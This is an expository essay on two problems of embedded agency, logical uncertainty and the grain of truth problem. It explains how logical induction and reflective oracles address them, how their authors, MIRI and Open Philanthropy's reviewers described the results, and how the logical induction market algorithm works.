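# Logical induction and reflective oracles: how far they solved two problems of embedded agency

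## Two problems for an agent inside its own world

An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on, and is smaller than that world. Every person is an embedded agent, and so is every robot that works in a room with others. The most fully worked-out theories of rational belief and choice instead describe an agent that stands outside its world, can represent every way that world could be, and knows everything its beliefs imply. Researchers who study embedded agency try to work out what rational belief and choice could mean for an agent without these advantages.

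Reflective oracles and logical induction are two prominent results in the study of embedded agency. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to model agents that reason about one another. Garrabrant and four co-authors published logical induction in 2016 to handle uncertainty about logical and mathematical facts. Both grew largely out of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

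### The agent outside its world

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from an idealized prediction problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. A predictor sees one bit at a time from an unknown source and has to forecast the bits that follow. In Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, the probability that coin flips fed to a universal computer, one that can run any program, would produce that program. Short programs therefore weigh more than long ones. As bits arrive, the predictor discards the programs that contradict them and uses the remaining ones to make its forecast.

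The mixture gives any stream of data at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that an ℓ-bit program gives it. The mixture's total surprise (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives the stream) is therefore at most ℓ bits greater than the program's. For a 1,000-bit program, the difference is at most 1,000 bits, however long the stream runs.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, extends the scheme from predicting to acting. In each round, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI keeps every program that would have produced the history so far and gives shorter ones more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon, averaging over what the environment might return and assuming that it will choose its best action in each later round.

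In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast such an agent, Emmy, with Alexei, who plays a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Three things that are true of Alexei are not true of her.

AIXI assumes unlimited computation. It considers only computable environments, but no program can carry out AIXI's reasoning, so the agent is computationally more powerful than its world. AIXI also assumes a clean boundary between agent and environment. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input, and the environment can affect the agent only through the observation channel. An embedded agent would have to consider only worlds that contain it, and Soares and Fallenstein listed identifying those worlds as an open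 technical problem.

The remaining assumption, realizability, is that the true environment is among the hypotheses to which the agent gives positive probability. Solomonoff's bound on prediction holds without it, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's beliefs may then oscillate forever, and that its estimates even of a simple average may be arbitrarily bad. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions all need the assumption. AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment comes from Solomonoff's distribution, but that is nearly the definition of AIXI. A more informative theorem covers a variant that uses Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. In the long run, this variant does as well as possible in any environment that behaves like a program with access to random bits.

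Realizability fails for Emmy because she is too small to hold an exact model of her world. That model would include an exact model of her, which would have to be as big as she is. AIXI has a related problem. Its hypotheses are programs, and no program reproduces AIXI's behaviour, so a world containing a second AIXI is generally not among the first one's hypotheses.

### A far-off digit of pi

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens by asking for the 10^100th digit of pi. The sensible answer is to give each of the ten digits a probability of about one tenth, even though chance plays no part in which digit it is. Well-known short programs for computing pi would find the digit if someone could wait long enough, but nobody can. In the record that Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) describes, a server took nearly 110 days to compute pi to 314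 trillion digits. The number 314 trillion has 15 digits, while 10^100 has 101.

No theorem about frequencies justifies the one tenth either. Mathematicians expect pi to be normal, which means that in the long run all digits, and all blocks of digits of equal length, appear equally often, but Google DeepMind's *Normality of mathematical constants* lists this as an open problem in every base. According to Scientific American's *Do the Digits of Pi Actually Contain All of Shakespeare?*, no one has proved that fives keep appearing after the quadrillionth digit.

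This uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called logical uncertainty. Yuan's 2016 example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers to which people gave informal odds. Levent Alpöge proved it on 20 November 2026 with internal models of the AI company Anthropic, according to djbinder (2026) in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The axioms of mathematics had always implied the result, but mathematicians did not know that until it was proved.

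Standard probability theory has no place for such a discovery. Yuan sets out the usual conditions for a coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences:

- A tautology gets probability 1.
- Equivalent sentences get equal probabilities.
- The probability of A equals the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B".

Suppose the 10^100th digit is 7. Then a finite calculation, however long, proves this from the axioms of arithmetic. For a reasoner who is certain of those axioms, "the digit is 7" is equivalent to a tautology and must get probability 1. Every other digit must get probability 0, so assigning one tenth to any digit is incoherent. This assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

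Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Ordinary probability can express doubt about which machine is in the box, but not the doubt of someone who has the full blueprint and still cannot work out which chute the ball will fall into.

The classic argument for coherence is that an incoherent reasoner will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. Avoiding every such loss is too demanding a standard for a limited reasoner. If it bets at one tenth on a digit it has not computed, anyone who has computed the digit can win money from it, and it can fully protect itself only by knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs. Logical induction replaces this standard with a weaker one, under which no efficiently computable betting strategy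 with bounded possible losses can make unbounded gains.

### Why updating on proofs is not enough

Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out any computable assignment of probabilities that is fully coherent with a theory as rich as arithmetic. A simpler remedy would be to start the reasoner with a computable prior that respects only the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not", and update it by Bayes' rule whenever someone proves a theorem. The reasoner's beliefs should then move towards coherence.

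Demski's *All mathematicians are trollable* shows that someone who states only true theorems, in a well-chosen order, can drive such a reasoner's belief in a sentence up and down at will. The simplest version of the proof, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, starts with any sentence x whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1, and assumes that the prior gives no theorem probability 0.

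1. Some theorem t has probability at most one half given x. If there were none, and every refutable sentence fell at or below one half, then the prior would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no computable procedure can do. And if some refutable sentence lies above one half, its negation is a theorem that lies below.
2. Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t". Show the reasoner a proof of that.
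3. The update removes the cases in which x holds and t does not, which is at least half the probability of x. It leaves the probability of "not x" untouched. The odds of x fall by half or more.

Ten such theorems take even odds down to 1 in 1,024 or lower. The reverse trick uses a refutable sentence c and the theorem "c implies x" to at least double the odds, and the troll can alternate between the two tricks. If arithmetic can neither prove nor refute x, the swings can go on forever. For the digit of pi, they can go on until someone computes the digit, which at the 10^100th place is effectively forever.

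A malicious mathematician could cause this problem, but Demski worries more that a reasoner might bring it on itself, simply by looking at proofs in an unlucky order.

*An Untrollable Mathematician*, also by Demski, presents a prior by Sam Eisenstat that escapes this result. The prior models a random process that draws sentences one at a time from a fixed distribution μ and skips any that contradict earlier ones. The reasoner treats this sequence as the order in which sentences are proved, so it updates on each sentence's position as well as on the sentence itself. Any unsettled sentence might be drawn next, and so might its negation, so its probability never falls below its own weight in μ or rises above one minus the weight of its negation. The reasoner's beliefs converge, and their limit depends only on which sentences the sequence eventually includes.

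Bayesian updating on proofs can therefore be made stable, but stability alone is less than one would want. As a commenter on *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* observes, the weights in μ sum to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a floor above any given ε. The probabilities of all the others can still swing almost from 0 to 1. There are infinitely many sentences about digits of pi, and the floors and ceilings give no reason to expect a probability near one tenth for any of them.

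### Players who simulate each other

Unlimited time would be enough to compute the 10^100th digit of pi, but it would not solve the second problem. Suppose two players in a game know each other's programs, and each plans to run the opponent's program, see what it does, and choose the best reply. Player 1 then simulates player 2, who simulates player 1, and so on without end. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley poisoned from what Westley will think that Vizzini thinks.

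Game theory usually ends the regress by assuming a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to pick each move with probability one third. This makes the players' beliefs consistent, but it assumes those beliefs from the start. It does not explain how players who start out uncertain, and learn as AIXI does, would come to play an equilibrium.

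In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such learning can succeed in an endlessly repeated game between Bayesian players. If each player's prior gives some weight to the others' actual strategies, the players learn to predict each other and their play approaches an equilibrium. This condition is called a grain of truth, and it is the game-theoretic counterpart of realizability. It is hard to meet because the other players are ideal reasoners too, and their strategies depend on their own beliefs about everyone else.

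In Wyeth and colleagues' version, the grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that meets two conditions for every player, whatever strategies from the class the others use. The player's beliefs must not give probability zero to anything that can happen, and some best strategy under those beliefs must belong to the class.

A small class of strategies can contain a best response to any prior over its own members. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, although both would gain from cooperating. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some round t (or forever) and defects from then on, but switches to permanent defection earlier if anyone defects. A player who is nearly sure that the other will defect in round 10 does best to defect in round 9, and "cooperate until round 9"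 is in the class. However, this result holds only for this one game, which the players must know in advance.

The largest class, that of all strategies, contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, and no useful prior covers it. The class of all computable strategies allows a prior, but the best reply to that prior is generally uncomputable, like AIXI, so it falls outside the class. A series of impossibility results followed between 1997 and 2005. Demski and Garrabrant write that realizability may be unrealistic for a single learner but may be inconsistent among several players.

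### Oracles and levels of computability

One solution is for the players to consult an oracle instead of running simulations. An oracle, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem). An ordinary oracle doesn't help players who consult it themselves, because it can answer questions about plain programs but not about programs that use the oracle. Such a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will halt, then do the opposite of the answer. Questions about these programs require a stronger oracle, and questions about programs that use the stronger oracle require one that is stronger still. A reflective oracle avoids this endless series by answering questions about the same programs that consult it, and by randomizing its answer where any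 fixed answer would be contradictory.

Wyeth and colleagues define several degrees to which a real computation could stand in for an imaginary device, and three of them matter here.

A function is computable if some program works out its value and stops. The digits of pi are computable, including the 10^100th.

A quantity is approximable from below if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that converge to the true value. For example, let h be 1 if a certain program halts and 0 if it runs forever. An estimator can start at 0, run the program, and switch to 1 if it halts. Solomonoff's probabilities can also be approximated from below, by running all programs side by side and adding 2^−ℓ whenever a program of length ℓ prints the stream in question.

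A quantity is limit-computable if some program's estimates converge to it, even if they move both up and down along the way. For example, suppose d is 1 if exactly one of two programs halts, and 0 otherwise. The estimate of d starts at 0, rises to 1 when one program halts, and returns to 0 if the other halts too. It changes at most twice and ends up correct, but an observer who sees a program still running can't be sure that the last change has happened.

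### Four things that "solved" might mean

Someone who calls either problem solved could be making any of four claims. The weakest is that someone has defined good reasoning exactly and shown that something meets the definition. For the digit of pi, the definition would have to allow a probability of one tenth but rule out a wild guess. For players who model each other, this would mean finding a large class of strategies with a grain of truth. AIXI provides such a definition for an agent outside its world.

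AIXI fails the next requirement, that an algorithm exists to compute it. The level of computability matters here, because a limit-computable object meets this requirement only in a weak sense. A program can converge on the answer, but its output never shows when it has reached it.

The algorithm may also have to be feasible, though researchers disagree about how much this should count. Soares and Fallenstein cite computer chess as a precedent for studying infeasible algorithms. Claude Shannon's idealized player of 1950 searches the full tree of moves and replies. No machine could finish that search, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to say why any practical shortcut deserves trust. Demski and Garrabrant also hold that answers to their puzzles need not run on any computer, but they warn that whatever makes a model intractable can also make it too unlike the thing it should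 explain. They criticize AIXI on these grounds, because it defines rationality only for an agent much bigger than its world.

The most demanding claim is that an agent can use the solution to act well, which good beliefs alone do not guarantee. An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world may learn what it will do, and it then has to judge actions it already knows it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, a simple agent of this sort takes a five-dollar bill instead of a ten because it has proved, by valid logic, that taking the ten would leave it with nothing.

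## Who called the problems solved, and in what words

In 2014 neither problem had an accepted answer, but one was stated much more exactly than the other. In MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein listed logical uncertainty and realistic world-models among the topics researchers still had to understand. On logical uncertainty, they asked how a limited reasoner could approximate a probability distribution over complete theories of logic, and what prior over logical sentences it should start from. Marcus Hutter and three co-authors had defined a desirable prior in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski had shown that no program can approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein found two other proposals, by Demski and by Paul Christiano, not fully satisfactory. They wrote that nobody yet knew which properties to want from such a prior, or which were possible.

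On realistic world-models, they asked for what they called naturalized induction, a version of Solomonoff induction for an agent inside its environment. It would have to specify which environments contain the agent, which of these count as simple, and how to score the agent's predictions.

The grain of truth problem came from game theory, and Hutter listed it as an open question in 2009. Its success condition is exact except for the vague phrase "reasonably large", so someone could claim to have met it, whereas logical uncertainty had no agreed test.

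### A formal solution and a partial one

In April 2016, MIRI spoke of solving two halves of logical uncertainty separately, but not of solving the whole problem. In *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced two papers based on work led by Scott Garrabrant. *Inductive Coherence* gives an algorithm that learns to respect logical relations between sentences. For example, a good reasoner should see that "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" cannot both be true, and give them probabilities that sum to at most 1, before it can run the program. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gives an algorithm that learns how often similar claims turn out to be true. A reasoner needs this skill to give each possible value of a far-off digit of pi a probability of one tenth.

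Soares described these as subproblems, "each of which we can now solve in isolation". The methods for one did not seem to help with the other. He left open whether a single algorithm could have both properties.

In June 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein presented *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* at a conference on uncertainty in AI. They claim "a formal and general solution to the full grain of truth problem". Using reflective oracles, they construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the ideal strategies for a wide range of priors over the class. They call their results purely theoretical, but also prove that a computation can approximate them arbitrarily closely. They acknowledge that if the players must also learn how their environment works, an agent that maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs may never learn to act well,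 even with a grain of truth.

MIRI was just as direct in its announcement, *New paper* (2016), writing that the results "resolve a longstanding open problem in game theory". A few days later, MIRI (2016) called the work "the first general reduction of game-theoretic reasoning to expected utility maximization". MIRI used one milder phrase in the announcement, calling the result a "surprising and somewhat satisfying basis" for approximate Nash equilibria in repeated games.

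The paper on logical induction followed in September. According to its abstract, a single algorithm learns logical patterns and also uses suitable statistics where truth looks random, so it answers the question that Soares had left open in April. Its authors still claimed less than Leike and colleagues had. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, write: "We propose a partial solution". They believe that their criterion covers "a portion" of what good reasoning about logic requires when deduction is limited. They list three drawbacks:

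- The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently.
- It does not decide what to think about.
- Its guarantees hold only in the limit, or come with poor bounds on how soon they take effect.

They conclude that their account of logical uncertainty is "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The difference in wording doesn't show that logical induction is the weaker theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues say a major obstacle in the field is that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Researchers instead list properties that a good reasoner intuitively should have, such as calibration, and study which ones a reasoner can have at once. A result that delivers many of these properties is strong evidence of progress, but no one can show that the list is complete. Of the four claims that "solved" might express, Garrabrant and colleagues claim part of a definition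 and a computable algorithm that meets it, and they expressly disclaim feasibility.

The claims in MIRI's publicity were equally limited. In September, its *New paper* (2016) introduced "a new model of deductively limited reasoning" and a "computable (though inefficient) algorithm". Its *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016) called the paper "our big announcement" and described what the algorithm learns to do, but did not call the problem solved.

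Soares drew the same contrast that month in a reply to outside reviewers, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He wrote that Löb's theorem and reflective oracles were strange tools for game theory, but that "they gave us answers". One of the questions he had in mind was whether a large class of strategies with a grain of truth exists. On logical uncertainty he reported "recent progress". He said he cared about logical uncertainty because choosing an action can be seen as searching for the input that makes a certain function large, which takes a principled theory of logical uncertainty as well as a theory of decisions. He found it worrying that researchers did not yet have either theory, even in principle. Soares was a co-author of *Logical Induction* and cited it as forthcoming in the same document, so he knew of the result when he wrote this.

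### What the reviewers read

The reviews Soares was answering came from an evaluation by Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and had four technical advisers and eight outside academics assess them. The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

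This verdict gives little information about either result. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers the two April papers and a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a theorem prover that reasons about its own logic. A fourth submission, an unpublished draft by Kosoy on approximate prediction, received mixed reviews that Open Philanthropy did not publish.

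Logical induction was the fifth result. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so no outside academic reviewed it. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, and both wrote reviews. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI considered this result more impressive than its older work, but reserved judgement until it could study a finished paper.

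None of the five submissions was about reflective oracles. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, partly because older work might include collaborations with Christiano, who was one of its advisers. Christiano co-wrote the original paper on reflective oracles, which may explain why it was not submitted.

Some of the published criticism nevertheless applies to logical induction, in which Garrabrant and colleagues concede similar weaknesses. One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* objected that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time, and suspected that no one could tell how close its current estimate was to the final one. An internal reviewer doubted that anyone could learn much from a promise about eventual behaviour when a system thinks for a while and then acts. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideals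 of induction were uncomputable, so he took "doubly exponential" to mean mainly "computable", and considered that progress. He agreed, however, that neither April paper was particularly compelling on its own.

Others were waiting for an independent opinion. In *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a forum thread from MIRI's autumn fundraiser, a sceptic welcomed the "buzz around logical induction" but noted that the people blogging about it were former staff or already close to MIRI. The sceptic had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI.

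According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), an unnamed outside machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field gave logical induction "a very positive review". Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) credited the logical induction paper with improving Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI's technical output.

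The endorsement came from one person and concerned only the quality of the work. Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, but that the case for the research having a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable had become more robust. A funder can accept that case and still regard logical uncertainty as largely unsolved.

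### The verdict in *Embedded Agency*

Garrabrant, who had led the work on logical induction, wrote the fullest later assessment from inside MIRI, *Embedded Agency* (2019), with Demski. They called logical induction "an early attempt" at a counterpart to Solomonoff induction that also covers uncertainty about mathematics. They listed logical uncertainty among the major open problems and described it as the problem of combining logic with probability. Without knowing how to do this, they wrote, "we can't characterize reasoning probabilistically about math".

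Taken literally, that sentence is hard to reconcile with a paper that proves dozens of theorems about probabilistic reasoning in mathematics. But Demski and Garrabrant wrote it while explaining why the problem is hard, before their paragraph on logical induction, so it may describe the difficulty more than the state of the field. That explanation doesn't apply to their list of open problems or to the phrase "early attempt".

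They were more generous about reflective oracles. They wrote that known solutions to the grain of truth problem had been quite limited "until recently", and that reflective oracles "provide a very general solution". But they warned of "several major limitations" in models of rational agents based on these oracles. The one they spelled out is that the agents must have unlimited processing power, and so must know all the consequences of their own beliefs. The solution for players who model each other therefore assumes logical omniscience, which a theory of logical uncertainty cannot assume.

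Demski and Garrabrant also kept naturalized induction on their list of problems. In 2016, MIRI pointed out that a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain copies of itself. That removes one of the obstacles Soares and Fallenstein had described, but it does not supply the theory they asked for.

### Three kinds of closure

Researchers may stop working on a problem because someone claims to have solved it or because they decide that a result is good enough to build on. They may also turn to other things without judging how far the problem has been solved.

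Leike and colleagues claimed outright to have solved the grain of truth problem. MIRI and Soares repeated the claim, and Demski and Garrabrant endorsed it with reservations. Nobody calls logical uncertainty solved in these documents. Soares came closest in April 2016 with a statement about the two halves of that problem, but he made it to explain what was still missing.

The evidence suggests that logical induction was judged good enough to use. In his autumn 2016 slides, *Logical Induction*, Critch (2016) set out several paths forward. These included improving the theory and using logical inductors as they were to ask new questions about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Critch's reason for the second path was that game theory and economics presume logically omniscient agents because good models already existed for those agents. Someone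 can follow this path without believing that the theory is finished. MIRI similarly recommended reflective oracles as a tool likely to be "quite valuable" for studying agents that understand and model each other.

The evidence that attention simply shifted elsewhere is weaker. In May 2016, MIRI announced a second research agenda, on machine learning, which Open Philanthropy expected to take up a significant fraction of the institute's time. MIRI had not yet published either result, so the new agenda can't have been a response to them. MIRI also kept the older agenda. In a guide to that agenda, to which it added a note in September 2016, MIRI still wrote of aspects of reliable reasoning "that we do not yet understand even in theory".

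Several researchers have treated one or both matters as unfinished since the results appeared:

- Demski and Garrabrant count logical uncertainty as open and object to the unlimited computation behind reflective oracles.
- Critch listed open questions in the theory of logical inductors, including how little one needs to assume.
- Kosoy has pursued a different theory of belief, based on incomplete models, which fix some features of the data and leave others open.
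- Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor returned in 2025 to the 2016 paper on the grain of truth problem, formalized it further, and spelled out definitions and algorithms it had left implicit. The post that announced their work, *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, suggests an alternative title: "A Formal Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem".

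## The case that logical induction settles logical uncertainty

In 2014 there was no agreed test for good reasoning about unproved mathematics. The strongest argument for logical induction is that it supplies one. "Logical Induction" states a single requirement on a reasoner's beliefs, gives an algorithm that meets it, and derives from the requirement most of the properties that logicians, philosophers and statisticians had asked for separately.

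### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 0.10 has to buy or sell shares in it at 10 cents each.

On each day n, the reasoner writes down a belief state, P_n, which is a finite list of sentences, each with a rational probability between 0 and 1. Any sentence not on the list has probability 0. The list records what the reasoner believes now, as distinct from what it could work out with more effort. For example, anyone looking at a written-out sum of fifteen ones can work out whether it is even, but has to count the ones first.

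Meanwhile, a deductive process proves theorems. D_n is the finite set of sentences it has proved by day n. For arithmetic, D_n could hold every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters from Peano's axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The reasoner sees these theorems as they arrive and tries to predict later ones before they are proved.

Shares need a value before the deductive process proves or disproves their sentences. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it follows the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not" and assigns "true" to every sentence in D_n. At first, the 10^100th digit of pi is both a 7 and a 4 in some plausible worlds, because nothing in D_n rules this out. Later theorems eliminate these worlds.

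A trader is a strategy for betting against the reasoner. For each day, it has a rule that determines which shares to buy and sell, given the prices through that day. The trader must be efficiently computable, meaning that a program can write out the rule for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

In symbols, let T_n(φ) be the number of shares in sentence φ that the trader buys on day n, with a negative number for a sale. Let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in world W and 0 if it is false. In that world, the day's trade is worth

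Σ_φ T_n(φ) · (W(φ) − P_n(φ)),

and the trader's net worth is the total of these amounts up to the present day. Now collect the trader's net worth on every day n, in every world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if this set of numbers has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

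The lower bound rules out a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss. Such a gambler can promise large winnings, but in some plausible world the losing streak continues and the losses grow without limit, so the gambler does not count as exploiting the market.

### A trade that breaks the criterion

Suppose that "the 10^100th digit of pi is 7" costs $0.40 every day, and so does its negation. Each day, a trader buys one share of each for a total of $0.80. In every plausible world exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth $1.00 and the trader gains $0.20 without knowing anything about pi or proving anything. After 100 days it is $20 ahead in every plausible world. These prices violate the logical induction criterion because the trader is never behind and its gains grow without limit.

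A slightly more complex trader shows how the criterion constrains prices that change from day to day. If the day's two prices are p and q, the trader buys 1 − p − q shares of each sentence, or sells if that number is negative. Its gain for the day is (1 − p − q)² in every plausible world, so it never loses. When both prices are 0.40, it buys 0.2 shares of each and gains 0.04. The criterion allows these gains only if their total over all days is finite, so p + q must converge to 1.

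A logical inductor can still make any finite number of mistakes, however bad. If someone set all its prices to zero on day 23, it would remain a logical inductor.

Other trades pay only when a proof arrives. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. At first the trader seems to be losing, because some plausible world makes all its shares worthless. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 30, the trader has been down by less than 15 dollars until then, and from that day it is 50 cents ahead on every share it has bought.

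A trader can even profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost 5 dollars. Once "A or B" appears among the theorems, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

### An algorithm that meets it

Garrabrant and colleagues' main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. This matters because a criterion that no program could meet would be of little use. Their algorithm simulates the traders and sets prices that none of them can exploit.

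1. List the traders. No program can tell in general which other programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid trading rule in that time, the algorithm uses the rule. Otherwise the trader does nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in the list. Trader number k starts on day k, so only finitely many trade on any one day.
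2. Limit their losses. For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy that can lose at most b dollars. It shrinks any trade that could take the copy below −b in some plausible world, and it stops the copy for good once the original trader's losses would have used up the budget. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so some budget is large enough never to interfere with it.
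3. Combine them into one trading firm. The firm adds up the orders of all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The firm's possible losses are at most the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is 2 dollars. If any copy made unbounded gains, so would the firm, since it makes a fixed fraction of every trade that the copy makes. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too.
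4. Find prices at which the firm cannot gain. The firm's order depends on the day's prices, which the algorithm has yet to choose. Consider an adjustment that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it is. At such a point, the firm either does not trade a sentence, buys it at a price of 1, or sells it at a price of 0. Nobody can gain by paying a dollar for a share that pays at most a dollar, or by giving shares away.

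The prices at the exact fixed point may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n in any world. It can check this because the firm trades finitely many sentences each day, which can be true or false in finitely many combinations. The firm's total gain never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. It therefore does not exploit the market, and so no efficient trader does.

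Theorems affect this algorithm only through the traders' budgets. A new proof rules out some plausible worlds and so changes how much each trader might have lost. Traders who bought sentences that turn out to be true can make larger trades, while those that keep backing falsehoods run out of money. The algorithm has no access to what the sentences mean. A day's theorems might amount to "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true", and the algorithm forms its beliefs about all of arithmetic from information of this kind.

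Solomonoff induction also pools many simple programs and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. But each of its programs has to predict the data, whereas a trader can contribute one small piece of logic. For example, when a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without predicting whether either is true.

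### Why trading has to be continuous

Brouwer's theorem applies only if small changes in price produce small changes in the firm's order. A sentence about its own price shows most clearly why this restriction matters. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 0.50". Logicians can construct χ by the method Gödel used to prove his incompleteness theorem, because the language of arithmetic can describe the program that sets the prices.

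If χ costs less than 0.50, it is true and a share pays a dollar. If it costs 0.50 or more, it is false and a share pays nothing. A trader who could buy one share at any price below 0.50 and sell one at any price from 0.50 up would therefore profit at every price. But a continuous trader has to move gradually from buying to selling. It might buy one share at 0.49, sell one at 0.51, and trade smaller amounts in between, with no trade at 0.50.

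The restriction in effect limits how precisely traders can read prices. They may add and multiply prices, take the larger of two numbers, and divide by numbers that are at least 1, but they cannot change their trades abruptly when a price crosses a threshold.

Now take a new sentence for each day, so that χ_n is "the price of χ_n on day n is below 0.50". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χ_n on day n converges to 0.50. Suppose instead that it fell below 0.49 on infinitely many days. On each of those days χ_n is true, and the deductive process will eventually prove it by working through the reasoner's own calculation. A trader could buy a share for less than 49 cents, wait for the proof, collect a dollar, and then look for the next low price. By holding at most one unproved share at a time, it would keep its possible losses small while its gains grew without limit. If the price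 rose above 0.51 on infinitely many days, χ_n would be false on those days, and a trader could profit in the same way by selling. The argument works for any margin around 0.50, however narrow. (The full proof uses smoothed versions of these traders.)

When the threshold is 0.80 instead of 0.50, the price converges to 0.80. It comes so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and the sentence looks about 80% likely to be true. "Logical Induction" compares this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking someone to judge the probability of the claim "you will give this claim a probability below 80% at ten tomorrow". The claim becomes false if the person grows confident in it and true if they come to doubt it, so a sensible person ends up very close to 80%.

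### What follows in the limit

Most theorems about logical inductors have the same kind of proof. If a property failed, some trader could profit from the failure forever, which the logical induction criterion forbids.

The first theorem, convergence, says that the price of every sentence φ settles to a limit, written P_∞(φ). If a price swung forever between below 0.40 and above 0.60, a trader could buy a share whenever it was low, sell whenever it was high, and gain at least 20 cents each time. Therefore, no computable order of theorems can troll a logical inductor in the way Demski described for reasoners that update on proofs by Bayes' rule.

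The limiting prices are also coherent. Theorems get probability 1, refutable sentences get 0, and all other sentences get probabilities that obey the usual laws of probability. This result justifies calling the prices probabilities. But an algorithm that Demski published in 2012 already had a coherent limit, so coherence in the limit can't be the main advance.

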